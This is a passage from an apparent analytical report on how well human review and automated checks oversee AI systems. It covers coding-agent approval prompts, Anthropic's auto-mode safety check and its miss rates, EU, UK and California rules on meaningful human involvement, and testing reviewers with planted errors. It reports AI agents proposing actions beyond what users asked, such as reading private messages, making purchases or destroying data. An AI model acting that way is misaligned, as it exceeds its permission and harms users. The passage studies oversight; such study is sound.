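People did much better in a smaller experiment that did not involve developers, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these overreaching actions.

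Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were for actions that the user had not requested. All three features should make bad actions easier to catch. But the two catch rates do not measure quite the same thing, because some of Yan's unrequested actions were harmless. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which does not seem like a serious failure of review.

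### Replacing most prompts with an automated check

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In this mode, an automated check allows or blocks most of the actions that a developer would otherwise have to approve. Recent versions start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or VS Code, except in organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law. Developers can still switch back to manual approval.

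Anthropic has a commercial interest in this change. Fewer interruptions let its agent do more work, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25 per cent more code submissions. The company also designed the test, built the check and published the comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But he noted that the check still misses 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

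The 89 per cent applies to commands that were clearly dangerous. In its March article, Anthropic reported testing an earlier version of the check on 52 risky actions that its agent had attempted during employees' work. The check missed 17 per cent of them, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It also wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

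In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a developer might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. She knows what she meant, so she could judge this better than the software if she read the approval prompt.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

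Using both the check and a person would have raised the total caught in the test only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Yan's experiment also gives some reason to doubt that developers would pay more attention to each request if they saw only a few doubtful ones. In one version, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had asked for. Reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more selective, and they still blocked only 53.9 per cent of the seven.

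The case for replacing routine approval with the automated check therefore seems fairly strong, even though Anthropic has an interest in it. The test would have to be very unrepresentative for clicking through prompts to work better. But the comparison is with people who approve by habit. Anthropic said in March that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

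A company that adopts the check should also correct any policy that says a developer approves every action.

### Why developers reject more plans than actions

Claude Code can also make a plan before it changes any code. The developer can approve the plan or tell the agent what to change. Users rejected 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions.

Part of this gap may arise because a plan combines many steps. Suppose a developer objects to 3 per cent of single steps, and a plan has 16 steps. If her objections are independent, she would approve about 61 per cent of plans (0.97¹⁶) and reject the other 39 per cent, even if she reviewed them no more carefully than single steps. She may also reject a plan because she prefers another design, rather than because she has noticed a danger.

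Even so, developers probably judge plans more seriously. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so the developer can compare it with what she wanted. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers interrupted their agents, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34 per cent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones.

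Organisations could therefore ask for human approval when a person has a whole proposal to consider. However, approving a plan gives little protection against harmful steps that the plan omits. A plan to repair a login page would probably not mention that the agent might delete the user accounts if the repair failed. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally also switches the session to auto mode, so approving the plan may be the developer's last decision before the agent finishes.

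### Shortcuts in reviewing the finished work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents. The developers described four kinds of work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They talked most about reviewing the result, and used four shortcuts to get through it:

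- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan in place of the work.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject.

The second shortcut is reasonable only if the tests are good. Suppose an online shop wants to take 10 per cent off every order, and its only test checks that an order of £100 comes to £90. Code that subtracts £10 from every order passes, and a customer who buys a £15 book pays £5. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure they covered everything the product should do. People would still have to judge whether the tests were adequate and notice, in this example, that checking one order is not enough.

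The fourth shortcut is the least safe, because it applies when the developer is least able to spot an error. One interviewee had released a feature in Go, a programming language the interviewee had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to not being a good judge of Go code. The developer put effort into the review but lacked competence, one of the five conditions for a real review.

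Other developers were stricter, including one who read and approved every line of serious software because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026, human review also prevented harm when a reviewer refused a harmful code change from an agent, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The interviews are better evidence that these shortcuts exist than of how common they are. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and agents have improved since 2025. But the larger survey by Wu and colleagues a year later found similar pressures. Half the developers surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69 per cent said line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents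 produce.

### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues expect agents to cause the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. A developer has to finish her own task while checking an agent that works faster than she can follow, so she approves more of its actions out of habit, and she also writes less code herself.

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues support part of this. One developer who wanted to change a font size first spent a long time working out the agent's code. But that developer was unfamiliar with the program, which is different from having lost the ability to read code. The earlier experiment with developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library is more relevant, though it measured a failure to acquire skills rather than a loss of them. Nobody has yet shown that developers catch a smaller share of an agent's errors after months of approving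 its work.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while the work is under way. Still, there are some signs of adaptation. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users do so more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often, as Wu and colleagues note. They may have learned when to step in, or they may just be giving the agent more chances to go wrong. Knowing what share of the agent's mistakes they catch would help settle this, but the usage data do not include it.

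Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers of AI systems often treat people's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make further careless approval more likely. The risk is plausible, but they do not show that this has happened with coding agents.

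A simpler version of the problem can arise without any training. Some tools use a person's past approvals to predict what she would allow in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may come from fatigue. If a developer approves 50 commands in a row without reading them, the tool may stop asking about that kind of command, even though she never considered whether to allow it.

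## What the law counts as real human involvement

The law often treats a decision differently when a person has taken part in it. A bank or a benefits office therefore has less freedom to drop its reviewers than a software company, which can stop asking developers to approve every command once an automated check does the job better. The legal difference gives organisations a reason to use reviewers, including nominal ones, so regulators and courts have had to work out whose involvement counts.

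### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

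The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations a reason to hire nominal reviewers. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applications a month. If the lender pays two clerks to click "confirm" on each refusal, it can argue that no decision was solely automated and that the article does not apply. Over 20 working days, each clerk would confirm 250 refusals a day, with just under two minutes for each.

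European regulators rejected this reading in joint guidelines that require oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture" (quoted by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*). The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2019 the UK's regulator, the ICO, warned that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). A loan officer who reads every file and agrees with the system 500 times out of 500 would therefore meet this test only if her bank can show that she read them.

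### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

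In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have found out how the score was calculated, because the bank did not know and SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, could have said that it had made no decision.

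The ruling does not ban credit scores, since the exceptions in Article 22 still apply. But involving a bank clerk does not take a score outside Article 22 if the clerk nearly always follows it. The court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether Article 22 applies if a bank departs from the score in, say, one case in ten. The court was also worried about a gap in protection in a chain of three parties, so the ruling may not apply to a bank that uses its own software and loan officers.

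The court's test measures how much the score influences the decision, but it is a weak measure of how well anyone judged the case. This suits the test's purpose, because a refused applicant needs to know how the score arose even if the clerk thought hard about the case. But it would be a poor test for nominal review, because an attentive officer who agrees with an accurate system would also fail it.

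The European Commission has since proposed that Article 22 no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the proposal. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The existing rules stay in force until the EU agrees on a final text.

### The EU AI Act

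The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what a reviewer must be able to do. It applies its oversight rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applicants, rank job candidates or assess benefit claims. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be in a position to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
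- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law and shows that the drafters knew reviewers might defer to the system. But research on the bias suggests that awareness is a weak remedy, and a supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning in the manual. Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which a regulator could use to demand more. It does not specify what share of errors an effective overseer should catch.

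The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A provider can test its review screens on people who have plenty of time, but the deployer sets the quotas. If a bank allows forty seconds per file, even a well-designed screen may not help, and the provider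 may never find out.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules for uses such as lending and hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published an amending regulation (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*) that moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

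### Britain's new definition

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new law adopts the regulators' idea and counts a decision as solely automated when it was made with "no meaningful human involvement".

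The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what counts as real human involvement. The reviewer should look at the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the discretion and authority to change the result. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count. The organisation should keep a record of how the person was involved.

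The reviewer also has to do this for every decision. The ICO says occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours and 480 files. She could spend a minute on each, or ten minutes on each of 48. The second plan may well catch more errors, but the other 432 decisions would be solely automated, and the organisation would have to give the people affected by them the safeguards. That seems fair, since it forces the organisation to admit which files nobody read. Decisions under the first plan should also count as solely automated if a minute is too short to judge a file.

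The British change may make nominal review less attractive, because an organisation that can lawfully automate a decision and offer an appeal has less to gain from pretending that a clerk made it. The incentive remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, because the restrictions on automating them are tighter. The safeguards also help only people who use them, and few of Cigna's patients were expected to appeal.

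It is too early to tell how the new definition works in practice. The guidance is still a draft and will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In May the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It had also examined recruitment and concluded that employers would need more safeguards than they seemed to have (quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). The complaint about the Home Office's IPIC tool also concerns what counts as meaningful human involvement.

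### California's rule for health insurers

California has a narrower law, the Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), in force since January 2025. A health insurer may use software to help review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its program is not an algorithm.

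The California rule is easier to enforce than a general requirement of meaningful review, because it specifies what the doctor must consider. An inspector can check whether the patient's history was on the doctor's screen and whether anyone opened it. A doctor who signed denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors did, could not plausibly claim to have considered each patient's history.

### What the rules leave out

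The loan officer in the bakery case needed five things to review the system's decision properly. The AI Act and the ICO's draft guidance cover them unevenly:

| Condition | EU AI Act | ICO draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Not named | Not named |
| Information | Overseers can interpret the output and know the system's limits | Reviewer considers the relevant data and factors |
| Competence | "Competence" and "training" | Suitably trained and qualified |
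| Authority | Can override or reverse the output | Can alter the decision |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not named | Not named |

A regulator could interpret the "necessary support" that the AI Act requires as including time and protection for reviewers, and the ICO says its list is not exhaustive. But time and protection are the conditions most often missing in practice. Cigna's doctors had seconds per claim, and Polish clerks feared their supervisors. An organisation can also document training and formal authority more easily than a reasonable workload.

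### Green's objection

Even a complete list of conditions would not satisfy Ben Green. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which they mostly cannot.

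Organisations can easily avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by having a person rubber-stamp them. Green says that giving reviewers discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the real rate. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents precisely defined "meaningful" oversight, and Green thinks its usual components either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to achieve.

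He then argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that a tool for predicting reoffending was imperfect, but let judges use it in sentencing because the final decision remained at their discretion. If such a system does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

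Green's claim about ability is too strong if it means that reviewers achieve nothing. He himself cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Reviewers in the heart-sound experiment and the Swedish screening trial also corrected the AI in many cases. But the variation between settings supports his main complaint that legislators require oversight without checking whether it works in the setting concerned.

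He proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval. An algorithm that violates basic rights would be ruled out regardless of who supervised it.

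Requiring evidence before deployment is sensible, but that evidence can go out of date as suppliers update their systems, errors become rarer and staff get used to agreeing with the system. Spatola therefore wants public agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after repeated use. A small council might struggle to pay for a good study, but could perhaps rely on another council's if the software, workload and staff were similar.

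### Do overseers stop discrimination?

The European Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested one of the hopes behind these rules in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train AI systems that predicted who would work or repay well. A "generic" version, which used gender and nationality among other facts, strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

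The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants performed. They assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's grades and 477 to see the generic AI's. Participants who saw grades knew which AI had produced them, and the researchers warned the generic AI group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how gender and nationality had affected each grade.

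People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

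Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance, so they were not deferring blindly. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice. Participants seem to have ignored much of the advice from both systems, but they ignored the discriminatory advice no more often than the rest, so a slight bias towards men remained.

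The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research service, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that, but it does not show that oversight made no difference, because it had no group in which the generic AI decided alone. The AI's choices would probably have favoured men much more than the participants' did. Participants also earned money for picking good performers but not for being fair, so the result may not hold for reviewers whose job is to look for discrimination. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described a similar conflict at work, where they tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

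### Someone to appeal to, and someone who answers

A defender of required review can accept most of this and reply that reviewers do more than catch errors. A person who loses a benefit needs somebody who can hear an objection and change the result. Mike (2026) argues that people need explanations of automated decisions to contest them, but that explanations are not enough without genuine human oversight and a right to challenge. A named official may also have to justify the decision later, which software cannot do.

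The argument is strongest for appeals. A reviewer who has only the computer's data may do no better than the computer, but a claimant can supply facts missing from that data, as some did in Michigan. Most experiments on automation bias don't test this, because nobody in them can contest a decision. Green counters that appeals put the work on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal.

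The argument is weaker for a reviewer who signs before the decision goes out. She usually doesn't speak to the applicant, so she adds nothing to the right to object unless she also handles the appeal. Her signature also doesn't make anyone properly answerable if she had no time to judge the case. The law could instead hold the organisation responsible for the outcome, whether or not a person signed.

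To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare offices that require a reviewer for every decision with offices that automate the decision and offer an easy appeal. Independent experts would recheck a sample of all the decisions, including those nobody appealed. If the offices without required reviewers corrected errors as often and as quickly, and left no more wrong decisions in place, Green would be right about such reviewers. If more wrongly refused people got their benefit or loan where a reviewer was required, the rule would be worth keeping even if reviewers caught only a modest share of errors.

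That comparison would not test Green's claim that oversight rules help bad systems gain acceptance. To test it, someone would have to check whether agencies buy less accurate systems when a law lets them point to a human reviewer. Court rulings such as *Loomis* show that this reasoning occurs, but not how often it affects what agencies buy.

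## Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can plant known errors in its reviewers' queue and measure how many they catch. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years, and researchers have studied the results closely.

### Weapons that exist only on the screen

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags and decide within seconds whether each one needs a search. Real bombs and guns almost never turn up. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the scan of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it works:

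1. The screener logs in with a personal ID, so every result goes on an individual record.
2. The software picks between 1 and 4 per cent of bags and adds a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item at a random position.
3. If the screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns at once whether the item was fictional.
4. If it was, the weapon disappears and she examines the same bag again. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag.
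5. The software records a hit or a miss.

The second look matters because the bag belongs to a real passenger and could also contain a real weapon. Under EU rules, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold need extra training. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

### What the scores measure

A high TIP score is useful only if the screener also finds real weapons. Buser and colleagues checked this at one European airport, using four years of records on 728 screeners and about 1.2 million inserted images. The airport had also run covert tests, in which recruits tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of 1,184 such tests. Screeners with TIP scores one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding the item, which would raise a typical screener's detection rate from 79 per cent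 to about 85 per cent.

TIP can therefore help to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones, although an earlier study found this link in one data set but not in another. It is less reliable for estimating how many weapons get through. Screeners scored higher on TIP than in the covert tests, so someone who catches 90 per cent of inserted weapons probably catches a smaller share of real ones. A bank that plants errors in its loan files should likewise expect its results to overstate the share of real errors its reviewers catch.

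One possible reason is that some inserted weapons look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their airport. They judged that 34 per cent showed either a flaw, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If reviewers learn to recognise planted errors by such signs, they are practising the wrong skill, and their scores are a poor measure of how well they catch real errors.

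The flaws seem to have had little effect at this airport. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search the images. The only flaw that made weapons easier to find was poor alignment, such as a bomb at an odd angle among neatly arranged things. It affected about one image in six. Without it, the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7 to 12.8 per cent. The flaws were also largely avoidable. Screeners saw a flaw or an implausible scene in 65 per cent of images when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but in only 8 per cent when it was in a bag.

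Repetition may be a bigger problem. The average TIP score rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but they could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had seen the same weapons too often. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more, starting with the easiest, once the average score approaches 90 per cent.

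### The American covert tests

Covert tests in the United States went much worse. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got potential weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officers who then patted him down missed a fake explosive taped to his back. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screening failed more than half the time in a later round of tests. When ABC suggested a failure rate of 80 per cent, a source said that was "in the ballpark".

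These figures come from leaks. The public version of *Aviation Security*, a 2019 report by the US Government Accountability Office, mentions deficiencies in screener performance in 2017 but omits the results. But chance is unlikely to explain the low catch rate in 2015. Three catches in 70 attempts give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 12 per cent for that rate.

American airports use TIP too. A checkpoint can have good TIP scores and still fail a covert test, because TIP tests only the person looking at the X-ray image. Fortune (2017) attributed the failures to screeners, their equipment or their procedures. The American testers also deliberately tried to get items past security, whereas TIP inserts images of weapons at random. The 79 per cent at the European airport covers only items hidden in baggage, which may partly explain why it is so much higher.

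For AI review, the equivalent of a covert test is to follow an error from the system's decision to the final outcome. A bank could plant a wrong refusal in a loan officer's queue to see whether she catches it. It could also submit a fictitious application that its system is likely to get wrong, and check the letter that comes back. The second test would show, for example, if the officer had corrected the decision but the correction never reached the letter.

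### Whether planted errors help people find real ones

TIP is also supposed to make screeners better at finding weapons, since people miss rare things more often and TIP makes weapons less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the 250 ordinary pictures contained a T, and the students got no feedback on these. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 extra pictures among them, each containing a T, and pointed out the T afterwards. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary pictures, and their false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the gain came from the impression that Ts were common, not from feedback alone.

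Other results are less encouraging. Jeremy Wolfe's team tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a simulation of breast screening, planting test cases did no better than having two people check each image. So planting errors can probably improve detection, but a bank shouldn't rely on it to do so.

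If planting errors does change how people search, it also changes the catch rate the bank wants to measure. Suppose a bank's system is wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, and the bank plants errors in another 2 per cent of the queue. Its officers now meet about five times as many errors, and may search harder. If the bank does this for one month and then stops, the measured catch rate will probably be higher than the real one for the rest of the year. The best solution is to keep planting errors at a low, steady rate, as airports do. The bank then measures the catch rate under its officers' normal working conditions, and any extra alertness is a benefit, provided false overrides do not rise too much.

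### A procedure for AI review

An organisation could adapt the airport method as follows:

1. Collect real errors from appeals, complaints and expert rechecks. Sort them by type and by how hard they are to spot.
2. Build planted errors that match them. Take a closed case with a known right answer, change the names, and attach a wrong recommendation of a kind the system has made before. Have a second expert confirm that the recommendation is wrong and that the file contains enough to show it.
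3. Prepare some cases with correct recommendations in the same way, to measure false overrides.
4. Put both kinds into the ordinary queue at random times. Tell staff that the tests exist, but not when they happen or which cases they are.
5. Stop every planted error before it takes effect. A hidden flag can block the letter or payment whatever the reviewer decides. Someone also needs to be on call in case she tries to telephone the fictitious applicant.
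6. Tell the reviewer the result straight away and show her the evidence she missed.
7. Record the results by reviewer and by type of error, replace the planted errors that everyone catches, and repeat.

The planted cases also have to stay out of the organisation's statistics and out of any data it uses to retrain the system.

Good test errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI models on 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first batch of errors was too basic for a useful test because the models found them so easily. Making better errors often required deleting text, so that a careful reader had to notice that something was missing. A bank could similarly plant a recommendation to grant a loan when the file contains no proof of income.

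Another test of AI reviewers, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), used a clean copy of each paper and three copies with four errors each, because putting all 12 errors in one copy would have made it unrealistically bad. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. Such a range is also useful in tests of people, since a reviewer who misses even the blatant errors is probably not reading the file.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. In a mammography experiment, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a cancer. A bank should therefore tell its officers about the correct recommendations they wrongly overrode as well as the planted errors they missed.

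Planted errors also cover only the kinds of error somebody has thought of. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. When students searched for the letters T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it had appeared in the extra pictures. Planting misread payslips may therefore do little to help an officer notice a forged one. The organisation can reduce this problem by adding new types of error whenever an appeal or audit reveals them, and by having an outsider design some without consulting the team. Some kinds will still be missing, so reporting "80 per cent of misread payslips and mixed-up customers" is more honest than reporting "80 per cent of errors".

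### How many planted errors are enough

If an officer catches 24 of 30 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 80 per cent. Her true rate could be quite different, because another 30 errors of the same kind might have gone better or worse. A standard formula for the 95 per cent confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

where p is the measured rate and n the number of planted errors. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, it runs from about 63 to 90 per cent. More planted errors narrow it slowly:

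| Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 83% | 44% to 97% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

In the top row, the bank divides 30 planted errors among five types. Six per type are too few to show which type this officer struggles with. The bank can pool results across the whole team to compare types of error, and across types to compare officers.

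Thirty planted errors are enough to show that a review is very weak. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents caught about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. If a bank's officer caught planted errors at a similar rate, 4 out of 30, the confidence interval for her detection rate would be roughly 5 to 30 per cent, so the bank could be fairly sure that she was missing most such errors.

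Ranking staff takes many more planted errors. Buser and colleagues calculated how much of the difference between screeners' scores was real and how much was luck. With about 100 inserted images per screener, 70 per cent of the variation was real, provided the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 80 per cent if the results have consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took an average of 214 images per screener. An officer who handles 60 files a day, 2 per cent of them with planted errors, would meet 30 planted errors in 25 working days but would need about 178 working days to meet 214. Where each review takes hours, as with consultants' reports, testing individuals may never be practical.

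These numbers are also relevant to the objection that secret tests damage trust. Staff would have good reason to resent a manager who disciplined someone over 30 planted errors, or who never told them that such tests existed. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that TIP monitored them, and the airport discussed the covert tests with them afterwards. In American Banker, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing results anonymously with the whole team. An organisation could also count planted cases towards reviewers' quotas, and check whether workload or a bad screen explains the misses before it blames anyone. These measures seem the best reply to the objection, but the case for them is mostly common sense, as the airport studies do not measure how screeners feel about the tests.

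### Why the false override rate matters too

An officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. Her catch rate therefore means little without her false override rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It assumes that each file gives the officer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong recommendations give a stronger impression on average, but some errors look fine and some correct recommendations look odd. She rejects a recommendation when the impression passes her personal threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also makes more false overrides, although she is no better at telling right from wrong. Her ability to tell them apart is called sensitivity, or d′:

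d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain the theory in more detail. Two imaginary officers show how it works:

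| | Catch rate | False override rate | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 5% | 0.84 + 1.64 | about 2.5 |
| Ben | 95% | 40% | 1.64 + 0.25 | about 1.9 |

Ben catches more errors, but on this measure Anna is better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. Someone who rejected 30 per cent of cases at random would have the same rate in both columns and score 0.

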